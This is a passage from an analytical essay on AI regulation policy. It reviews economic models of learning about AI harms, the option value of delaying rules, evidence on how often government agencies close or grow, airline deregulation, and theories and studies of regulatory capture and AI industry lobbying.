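In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption. In his main model, people discover harms only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 3 in each if it is harmful, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. If they could learn nothing, they should adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 33%. If one period of full use would reveal whether AI is harmful, and they could then stop, they should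 adopt it at any probability up to about 49%, because what they learn in the first period lets them avoid damage in the second.

If adoption is irreversible, the best choice depends on people's initial beliefs. Optimists should adopt AI more slowly than they otherwise would, while pessimists may have a reason to try it on a small scale. But the argument for hurrying no longer holds if laboratories can discover harms without public use.

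Gans thinks laboratory testing suits medicines and physical products better than technologies whose effects depend on how people respond. For example, students might lose motivation because of AI or find new ways to learn from it, and it would be hard to predict which in a laboratory. His argument for learning through use is convincing for harms of this kind. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Gans was writing mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity.

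More recently, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. It assumes that people learn partly by expanding a technology and partly by letting time pass, and that expansion is irreversible. It recommends that the regulator limit how much a company can expand in each period and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. The regulator does not need to know what the company knows. If the company chooses to expand more slowly than the limit allows, society benefits too, because the company is assumed to be more willing to take risks than society is.

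Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this kind of limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. They do not say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it.

They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a lot by building them. This supports Gans's point about learning through use, but it is weak evidence that AI is safe. At the speed of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster would reduce a 20% probability of disaster only to about 18%.

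Time may also help make a technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe from AI at around 1% and to delay development by no more than a year. In his scenario, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Safety research would have to reduce the danger from the final model by a factor of 57, which would take about 17 months even if a laboratory used all its computing power for it.

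Gan calculates a range for how productive safety research must be, because development also needs compute. No policy could keep both promises if the research were less than 57% as productive as his scenario assumes. If it were about a fifth more productive than that minimum, one policy would work. The laboratory would do only safety research at first, then develop AI at the original full-speed pace, reaching every stage a fixed number of months late. This policy would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

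Gan took these numbers largely from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. His more reliable conclusion is that delay protects people only if someone uses the time well. A government that simply waits for evidence about AI does not gain this protection.

### Can a government keep its power in reserve?

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses option value to argue against passing AI laws early. In finance, a "real option" is a company's right, but not obligation, to make an investment later. He thinks regulators are in the same position because they can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they understand the problem. On this view, a new rule should be worth more than the flexibility regulators lose by adopting it.

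Rinehart thinks waiting would not leave the public unprotected. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already apply to AI, and points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He particularly objects to rushed state laws and thinks speculative risks are a matter for the federal government. For existential risks, he argues that "detection is more important than prevention".

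California's SB 1047 shows why early rules can be a mistake. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. As Winter and Bullock point out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model a few months later after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold.

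But a right to act later is valuable only if it can be used. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier research finding that a delayed decision counts as a real option only if the company has a credible right to act, limited losses and a meaningful choice to make later. A government could fail each of these tests. It might lack the legal power to stop a dangerous model, suffer a catastrophe while it waits, or find that the technology has become too widespread to control.

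The last of these problems is part of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains that people cannot foresee all of a technology's risks while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time the risks are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended governance that adapts to new evidence, and did not think the dilemma was hopeless.

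Whether existing powers are enough is also disputed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which itself criticizes early technology laws, quotes a legal scholar who thinks existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively. Many of the powers on Rinehart's list also work best after someone has been harmed. They suit cases such as a faulty product or a discriminatory hiring system, but would help little against a catastrophe.

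Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that governments should avoid burdensome rules for now, but they think governments must prepare while they wait. Expertise is especially hard to acquire quickly, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary and American agencies hire slowly. In Pindyck's example, if the government needed five more years to set up its policy after the evidence arrived, the value of waiting would fall from $0.59 billion to about $0.48 billion. It would therefore be worth spending up to about $0.1 billion today on preparation that avoids this delay.

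Rinehart's own emphasis on detection supports some of this preparation. Officials cannot detect a dangerous ability in a model unless they can access the model and have people who know how to test it. The disagreement is therefore about how much capacity a government should build in advance and which powers it should have.

Too much preparation could lead to unnecessary regulation. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and they rely on elected politicians to prevent this. They also say the measures they propose, such as reporting and testing, give officials little power to abuse, although a later legislature could add stronger powers.

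Rinehart accepts that holding powers in reserve gives a regulator flexibility but creates uncertainty for the companies it might regulate. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A government that keeps its options open may therefore discourage some innovation even if it passes no rules.

A decision to wait can also be hard to reverse. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because they thought Congress would be unlikely to repeal it or to pass a substantial federal law in its place. They note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. If Congress is that slow, the option to regulate later is worth less than Rinehart suggests, but a mistaken licensing law would also be hard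 to repeal.

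## Do agencies close, or do they last and grow?

Governments close agencies more often than people commonly think, but they usually hand the work to another body. Closing an unnecessary regulator does little for companies if a successor enforces the same rules. The closure rates implied by the two best-known American counts differ more than tenfold, mostly because the researchers included different agencies and defined closure differently.

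### How often do agencies close?

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count of agency closures in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 27 had closed by 1973. That is 15% over fifty years, or about 0.3% a year. Some later summaries compare the 27 closures with 421 agencies, a total that also includes agencies founded after 1923. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, gives the closure rate as 27%, apparently mistaking the number of closures for a percentage.

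Kaufman compared lists of agencies from 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency created and closed between those years. He also looked only at executive departments, which contain many of the state's oldest functions. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, quote his admission that the selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". They traced 63 federal bodies founded between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, so neither of Kaufman's lists could have included them. Sixteen still existed in 2007.

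Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the federal government's official manual to identify 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory, multinational, educational and research bodies. The government had closed 251 of them by the end of 1997. Lewis reports this as 62%, but 251 is 59% of 426.

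The yearly termination rate is the number of terminations divided by the number of agency-years, where an agency that existed for 23 years contributes 23. Lewis's statistical analysis covers 6,477 agency-years, which makes the rate about 3.9%. Glor uses a slightly smaller version of the same data but divides by calendar years, as if every agency had existed since 1946, and gets a misleadingly low 1.12% a year.

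Lewis's definition of closure raises his closure rate. He counts an agency as closed if the government abolished it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Changing only the name or moving an agency intact does not count. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, gives the example of the Drug Enforcement Administration, which replaced four narcotics agencies. All four count as closures, although the government was strengthening drug enforcement at the time.

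The British government closed agencies even faster. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) followed 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They counted 420 closures, including mergers and splits, in 5,713 agency-years, or 7.4% a year. Almost half of the agency-years belong to advisory bodies, which Lewis left out.

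The table applies the earlier cost formula to each rate, assuming that the regulator costs $100 million in its first year, its costs grow 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%.

| Agencies counted | Termination rate | Average life at that rate | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman: US agencies that existed in 1923 | 0.3% | about 330 years | $7.7 billion |
| Boin and colleagues: New Deal bodies | 2.5% | about 40 years | $2.9 billion |
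| Lewis: US agencies founded 1946–1997 | 3.9% | about 26 years | $2.0 billion |
| Greasley and Hanretty: UK arm's-length bodies | 7.4% | about 14 years | $1.2 billion |

The difference between the two closure rates matters most if the regulator's yearly cost grows quickly. At Kaufman's rate, the expected total cost grows without limit if the yearly cost rises by 3.3% or more a year. At Lewis's rate, this happens at 6.9% or more. Kaufman's rate is too low for agencies in general, but Lewis's is too high for a regulator whose work a successor would take over.

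### What happens to the work after a closure?

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways, closed at the end of 1995. It counts as a closed agency, but Congress created the Surface Transportation Board to take over its remaining work, so railway regulation continued without a gap.

By then, the ICC had lost most of its power. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 had let railways set most of their own prices and made it much easier to start a trucking company. The large savings for shippers came from those laws, fifteen years or more before the ICC closed. The requirements companies still face are therefore a better guide to whether a false alarm has ended than whether the agency exists.

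The Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology since 1972, also lost its function when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The new Republican majority said it was cutting the legislature's own spending. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reports that many Republicans also resented the office's expansion beyond its original charter into areas such as health care. Nobody took over the work at the time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began doing technology assessments on a small scale in 2002 and set up a larger team for them in 2019.

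Outright endings like this one are in the minority. Glor reports a study by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood of 2,245 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Terminations made up 14% of the changes, and successions, in which one organisation replaced another, made up 49%. If Lewis's closures divided in the same proportions, only about two in nine would have ended the agency's work, and the work itself would have ended at a rate of about 0.9% a year. The two studies used different definitions, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that government work lasts much longer than the organisations that do it.

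### Which agencies survive?

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. A president can often undo an executive order without Congress, but abolishing a statutory agency usually takes new legislation. New Deal bodies created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with about 31 years for other New Deal bodies.

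An agency was about 67% more likely to close under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk of closure roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House. It more than tripled when one party had held both at the agency's founding and the other party later held both.

Regulators outlast most other agencies. Lewis estimated that a regulator had a 48% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies with similar characteristics. The 48% figure corresponds to a constant termination rate of about 1.5% a year. That rate is probably the best starting point for a proposed AI regulator, and using it would make the expected cost in the table about $4 billion. However, the rate still counts many reorganisations as closures.

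Congress can also make an agency more durable by shielding it from the president. Agencies exempt from the normal White House review of their budget requests had close to a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20% for others. Fixed terms for an agency's leaders raised the chance from about 25% to 35%, and rules requiring members from both parties more than doubled it. But commissions without such protections were less durable than agencies with a single head.

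Lewis's explanation is that shielded agencies stay closer to what the middle member of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close them. He had to assume this because no measure of policy works across hundreds of agencies. An AI agency modelled on the NRC would have fixed terms and members from both parties, so on his figures it would be unusually hard to close. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* may weaken that protection by making the agency's leaders easier to dismiss.

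### Do governments close the agencies they no longer need?

Carpenter and Lewis proposed that an agency's risk of closure should start low, rise as failures accumulate, and fall again if the agency proves itself. When politicians create an agency, they do not know whether it will be competent or follow their wishes, and they learn mostly from rare, visible failures. They wait for evidence because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo. Scholars had previously assumed that an agency became less likely to be closed every year as it gained allies among the groups it served.

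The history of 398 American agencies, 227 of which closed, broadly matched this prediction. Carpenter and Lewis's estimates of the age at which agencies were most likely to close range from about 5 to 12 years. They also found that closures were less common when the government had a large deficit. Closing an agency is expensive at first because of severance pay, relocation and concessions to the agency's supporters, although politicians often say they are doing it to save money.

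If politicians learn mainly from visible failures, they may never learn that a precautionary regulator was unnecessary, because its accident-free record would look like success. The regulator would also become less likely to close after its first decade or so. Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether closures follow failures, so the argument about learning from failures is a plausible extension of their model.

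British evidence is another reason to doubt that governments close the right agencies. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the UK's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Agencies that did badly against their targets were no more likely to close than those that did well, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention.

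Greasley and Hanretty studied a different group of British bodies and found no sign that governments were more likely to close agencies created by ideologically distant predecessors. Regulators were only about half as likely to be closed in a given year as bodies that represent consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty think governments hesitate to close regulators because investors might see a closure as a broken promise. That would be a sensible reason to keep a useful regulator, but it would also protect an unnecessary one.

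A high termination rate does not show that governments correct their mistakes, because a government could close 4% of its agencies every year and still keep the unnecessary ones.

### Closures since 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. His administration then tried to close several agencies, with mixed results.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in March 2025 that the government was cancelling 83% of the US Agency for International Development's programmes, and the State Department took over what remained of the agency that July. The Department of Education has been harder to close. Trump ordered his education secretary to prepare it for closure, and it cut almost half its staff and began moving programmes elsewhere. But only Congress can abolish the department, and in February 2026 Congress passed a budget that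 continued to fund it.

The most relevant case is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. In February 2025, its acting director told employees to stop almost all work. Courts delayed his plans for mass layoffs, and Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half. The administration then argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw money from the Federal Reserve, its usual source. A judge rejected that argument at the end of 2025, and the bureau asked for new funds in January 2026.

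Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency by executive order to carry out many of the reductions, and planned for it to operate until July 2026. In November 2025, the head of the federal personnel office said it no longer existed as a centralised body.

These cases show that a president can disable an agency without closing it. Carpenter and Lewis left such cases out of their study, partly because they thought them rare. For companies, a disabled regulator is a poor substitute for repeal, because a later president could rebuild it. Under approval regulation, staff losses could even leave companies worse off by lengthening the wait for a licence.

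### Why do mandates grow?

An agency can also become more expensive without anyone deciding that the original danger was worse than expected. Scholars have proposed several reasons why agencies' mandates grow, and more than one can apply at once.

One cause is that officials receive more blame for accidents than for the harm caused by delay, which is harder to see. Carpenter and Lewis observe that agencies rarely make the news, and that the news is usually bad when they do. Suppose an official licenses an AI model that then helps someone cause a disaster. Journalists can identify the victims, the official and the warning the official missed. If the official instead delays a model that would have helped scientists find a cure, nobody can name the patients the cure would have saved. The official therefore has a strong reason to demand another test, and after an accident the agency has a reason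 to demand that test from every developer.

Budgets can encourage growth too. An agency can justify a larger budget by pointing to its inspections, investigations and new rules, but it would struggle to do so if it reported finding little to do. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that senior officials try to maximise their budgets because larger budgets bring them higher pay, prestige and power. The claim about pay is doubtful, since Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap reported in 1989 that working for a fast-growing federal agency did little to raise an employee's salary. Officials may still want larger budgets for other reasons, such as a sincere belief in their work.

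Powers that a government takes during a crisis can outlast it. The economic historian Robert Higgs called this a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In his account, a war or depression creates a demand for action, and the government takes new powers. When the crisis ends, it gives up some of them but keeps more power than it would have had without the crisis. By then, new agencies have staff and supporters, courts have approved the new powers, and the public has become used to them. Roosevelt used a First World War law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, as his legal basis for closing the nation's banks in 1933.

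Legislatures and courts also add duties, sometimes against an agency's wishes. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars and would not use that authority if it did. The Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the Clean Air Act did cover these gases and that the agency needed a better reason for refusing. In 2009 the EPA formally found that the gases endangered the public, and it began regulating them. This part of its mandate grew because Congress had written a broad law decades earlier and outsiders went to court to enforce it.

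### Has growth been the rule?

The *Code of Federal Regulations*, which contains the federal government's standing rules, grew from about 23,000 pages in 1960 to more than 180,000 by 2020. Page counts are a crude measure of regulation, because exemptions add pages just as prohibitions do. They also combine rules from new agencies with the expansion of old ones, so they cannot show how quickly a typical regulator's mandate grows. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that average rate, although the cost formula is very sensitive to it.

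The evidence for Higgs's ratchet is mixed. Federal spending rose from about 10% of the American economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but had fallen to about 11% by 1948. Most of the New Deal bodies closed too. Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress had abolished 83% of those that disappeared, so the party that created them usually closed them. But the survivors include the Social Security Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which changed American life far more than most of the bodies that closed. Higgs was also writing mainly about the scope of government power, which spending and closure figures do not measure well.

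The Consumer Product Safety Commission shows how an agency can shrink and then grow. Congress created it in 1972 to protect people from dangerous household goods. Its staff fell from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. That year, companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded the next year by setting strict new lead limits and requiring that independent laboratories test children's products. Small toymakers complained that they could not afford the tests, and in 2011 Congress relaxed some of the requirements, but the commission's mandate remained much larger than before the recalls.

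Britain's Food Standards Agency had the opposite experience. The government created it in 2000 after a decade of food scares. Greasley and Hanretty recount that a new government considered abolishing it in 2010, but instead moved its responsibility for food labelling and authenticity to departments run by ministers. Investigators later discovered that companies had been selling horse meat as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. Whether or not the link was fair, politicians who reduce a regulator's mandate risk being blamed for the next accident, a risk they avoid by leaving the mandate alone.

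Courts and presidents can also shrink an agency's mandate. The Supreme Court narrowed the EPA's authority over power stations in 2022, and in February 2026 the agency withdrew its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases. Powers gained by reading an old law broadly may be easier to remove than powers granted by a new statute, because a later administration can try to change the interpretation without Congress.

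### How the United States deregulated its airlines

Airline deregulation is a well-known case of a government ending a major regulatory system. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, which routes they could serve and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications to enter the business and granted none.

The forgone benefits were unusually easy to see. The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so the fares it regulated could be compared with those on flights within California or Texas. In 1974, a passenger could fly the 338 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco for about $19, while the 399 miles from Boston to Washington cost about $42. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised such differences in hearings the following year. The economist Alfred Kahn, who became chairman of the board in 1977,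 then loosened its rules and supported its abolition, contrary to Niskanen's theory of how agency heads behave.

Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. The Civil Aeronautics Board lost its power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and it closed at the end of 1984. The Department of Transportation took over some of its duties, including consumer protection and international routes, but the system of controlling domestic fares and competition ended.

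Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that deregulation was worth about $6 billion a year to travellers and $2.5 billion a year to airlines, in 1977 dollars. The estimates rely on a model of what would have happened under continued regulation. If they are roughly right, the board's regulation cost the country many times the board's budget.

This history supports both sides of the argument, because Congress did abolish a costly system and the agency that ran it, but only after forty years. The reformers also had an advantage that critics of a precautionary regulator would usually lack. The board controlled prices and competition, while the Federal Aviation Administration was responsible for safety and kept its powers. Congress could therefore abolish the board without deciding that flying was no longer dangerous.

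Even so, the 1978 law that ended one programme also created another. To reassure small towns that feared losing their flights, Congress promised to subsidise them for ten years. It later extended the subsidies and then made them permanent, and the programme was still running in 2025.

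## How do a regulator and its industry change each other?

The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out of the business for forty years, which benefited existing airlines. Regulatory capture occurs when a group, usually the regulated industry, steers a regulator towards its own interests and away from the public's. Capture is a problem for a precautionary regulator whether or not the danger is real. Companies that profit from the rules have a reason to keep them in force after a false alarm, while companies that dislike the rules may weaken protections against a real danger until they protect nobody.

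### What can an industry gain from regulation?

For much of the twentieth century, most economists assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the state runs that regulation "primarily for [the industry's] benefit".

Stigler treated regulation as a trade. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can supply both, for example through donations, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. In return, the state can subsidize the industry, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler thought established companies would usually prefer a barrier against newcomers to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. He used this to explain American quotas on imported oil, which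 cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

The quotas survived because their cost was spread across so many people. The five billion dollars a year came to about $25 for each American, too little to make most people study oil policy, while a refining company had a great deal at stake.

Stigler's best evidence came from limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the 48 states, limits were stricter where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed most seriously with trains there, and looser where more farms had trucks and where roads were better. Together these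 three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. Stigler acknowledged that a second test, on when states began to license barbers, dentists and nine other occupations, gave much weaker results.

Even the truck result has an innocent explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that states with few people tend to have long rail journeys, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They also point out that Congress deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of Stigler's article, and that businesses had opposed many of the period's new environmental and consumer laws.

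Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, changed the theory so that regulators answer to more than one group. In his basic model, a regulator tries to maximise

majority = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

where *N* is the number of voters, *n* is the number who gain from the regulation, *f* is the net chance that someone who gains will support the regulator, and *h* is the net chance that someone who loses will oppose it. A larger favour to the industry raises *f*, but it raises *h* too.

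An invented example shows why the industry then gets less than it wants. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and buyers would take 20 million units if it were free and one million fewer for each dollar of the price. A cartel would charge $10 and earn $100 million. At $9 it would earn $99 million, and buyers would be $10.5 million better off. A regulator who cared only about votes would therefore set a price below $10, because the last dollar of the price adds little to the industry's profit but annoys customers a lot.

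The regulator can also treat some customers or companies differently from others, by giving some customers lower prices or making some companies pay. Stigler had noticed this in the oil quotas, where the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Small refiners got more because small companies have a lot of political influence relative to their output.

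An AI regulator would face many such groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, but that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors, banks and the media. Any of these groups might press a central regulator to restrict AI in the name of safety. This is a forecast, but it fits Peltzman's model better than Stigler's.

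Peltzman later concluded that Stigler was wrong about how regulation usually begins. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, he writes that industries often resist new regulation, then play a large part in how it operates. After that they tend to defend it, because they have learned to work with it.

He saw this himself in 1971, as a White House economist working on a plan to deregulate railways and trucking. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, summoned the planners and told them that most members of Congress had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts. The plan failed. Four years later Ford was president, inflation was high, the government was paying for bankrupt railways, and he made the same reform a priority. Congress passed it by 1980. The industry was organised well enough to preserve a costly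 system until keeping that system became politically damaging.

### How can companies influence regulators without a bargain?

An official can also come to favour an industry without being promised anything. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), Kwak describes regulators who believe they are serving the public, but who get their information from the companies they supervise, socialise with their staff and gradually adopt their view of the world. An official who hopes to work in the industry later also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

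Kwak's main example is American banking before the 2008 financial crisis. In 1992 a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in the courts, the agency that supervised national banks proposed a rule defining late fees as interest. Under that definition, Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported the customer, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency. Several agencies later relaxed rules in ways that banks wanted and that made the crisis worse.

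Kwak still does not think all of this deregulation can be called capture. Freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules might have made credit cheaper, and many informed people believed that lighter regulation would help the public. A policy that turned out badly may also have been reasonable when officials chose it. He considers some decisions much harder to defend, such as letting a failing bank backdate new capital so that it looked healthier than it was.

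Precautionary regulators may be especially open to this kind of influence. When a danger is uncertain, officials have little experience with which to check what companies tell them. For frontier AI, a few laboratories hold much of the relevant evidence.

### How can anyone tell whether a regulator is captured?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people make the accusation far too easily. They ask anyone who claims capture to show three things:

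- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove it wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and towards the interests of the industry or another special interest;
- that the group intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most accusations fail on the last point. Critics show that a company gained from a rule and infer that the company arranged it. But almost any rule makes some people richer and others poorer, so critics can almost always find someone who gained. Carpenter and Moss give the example of limits on cotton dust in American textile mills. Once the large mills had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but the rule might also have lasted because it was popular, or because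 Congress finds any law hard to change.

The evidence for regulatory capture can be thin. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it got, the more it would see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected capture to happen.

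Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to passing the test in the United States. There is good evidence that its rules hurt the public and helped the airlines, but they consider it unproven that the airlines' actions caused the policy.

Such a strict test will miss some real capture, as they admit, because companies seldom write down an intention to harm the public. A charge of capture that fails the test is unproven, but the failure doesn't show that the regulator is independent.

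Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes the regulator less useful, but the public still gains from having it. In the earlier break-even formula, weak capture lowers *e*, the share of the harm that the regulator prevents, and may raise the regulator's cost. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer.

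Industry influence can also push towards less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and think most plausible recent cases of capture are of this kind. An AI regulator might end up checking very little just as easily as it might help large companies shut out small ones, which is what its opponents usually warn about.

### Who is influencing AI policy?

Experts on AI policy worry mostly about weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

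| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Several described companies that publicly support regulation for their own reasons, such as making competitors adopt practices those companies already follow.

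The study usefully describes how the process looks to people near it, but it cannot show how much any channel changed policy. Showing people a list may also have led them to name things they would not have thought of. By the test above, the study is evidence of attempted influence, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has happened.

More recent work has directly measured one channel of influence, the public comments that American agencies generally have to invite and consider before they make a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in them. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, contrary to what we would expect if companies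 were overwhelming officials with technical material. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone. But companies can also present evidence in private meetings, and counting citations does not show which comments officials acted on. The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses in other industries have disproportionate influence on final rules. However, a study of 854 federal rules found that when an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time.

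Companies have begun to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, and its lobbying does not always succeed. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had urged the Senate to keep the ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to the *Financial Times*, but the Senate removed it.

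### Does waiting let the industry become too strong?

In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) argues that this kind of power will grow with the industry. He accepts that people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it. But use also makes the industry larger, giving it more employees who vote, more money to donate and more districts in which it matters. By the time policymakers know which rules they need, they may be unable to pass them. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which he says became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

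His argument weakens the case for waiting. In Pindyck's pollution example, waiting is slightly better than acting at once, provided the government can still adopt the policy in year ten. Acting at once is better if there is more than about a 15% chance that the polluters will be able to block the policy by then.

Callander proposes that the legislature create a new agency for AI before the industry is strong, or at least decide in advance which existing agency is responsible. He thinks a dedicated agency would be harder to capture. That is doubtful, because an agency that regulates only one industry depends on it for information and has no companies from other industries to counter its influence. He suggests that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau might have prevented harm had it existed sooner, but the bureau's troubles since 2025 show that a new agency is also vulnerable to politics.

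Callander also suggests keeping economic power from turning into political power, for example by separating the richest parts of the industry from the parts that employ the most people. The mechanism is credible, but he presents no data, and nobody has measured how fast policymakers lose control.

### How do rules change an industry?

Regulators also shape companies, most simply by imposing costs that are the same for large and small companies. For example, Scott Alexander's figure of $25 million for safety testing would add 0.1% to a $25 billion training budget but 10% to a $250 million one.

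A legislature can exempt small companies from some rules, as California's SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But exemptions can encourage companies to stay small. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many companies had just under 50 employees in France, where extra labour rules began to apply at 50.

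Companies also design products to fit the rules. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a small car launched in 2000, to count legally as a light truck. American law required a minimum average fuel economy for each company's trucks, and counting a small car as a truck raised Chrysler's average. Developers of reactors and new medicines similarly make choices based on what a regulator is likely to approve.

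Callander adds a political reason for products to become alike. The first companies in a market also gain influence first, and they may lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies then find it less risky to copy that technology than to try another. If this happened with AI, a standard written for today's models could discourage research into safer kinds of model.

### What did Europe's data protection law do?

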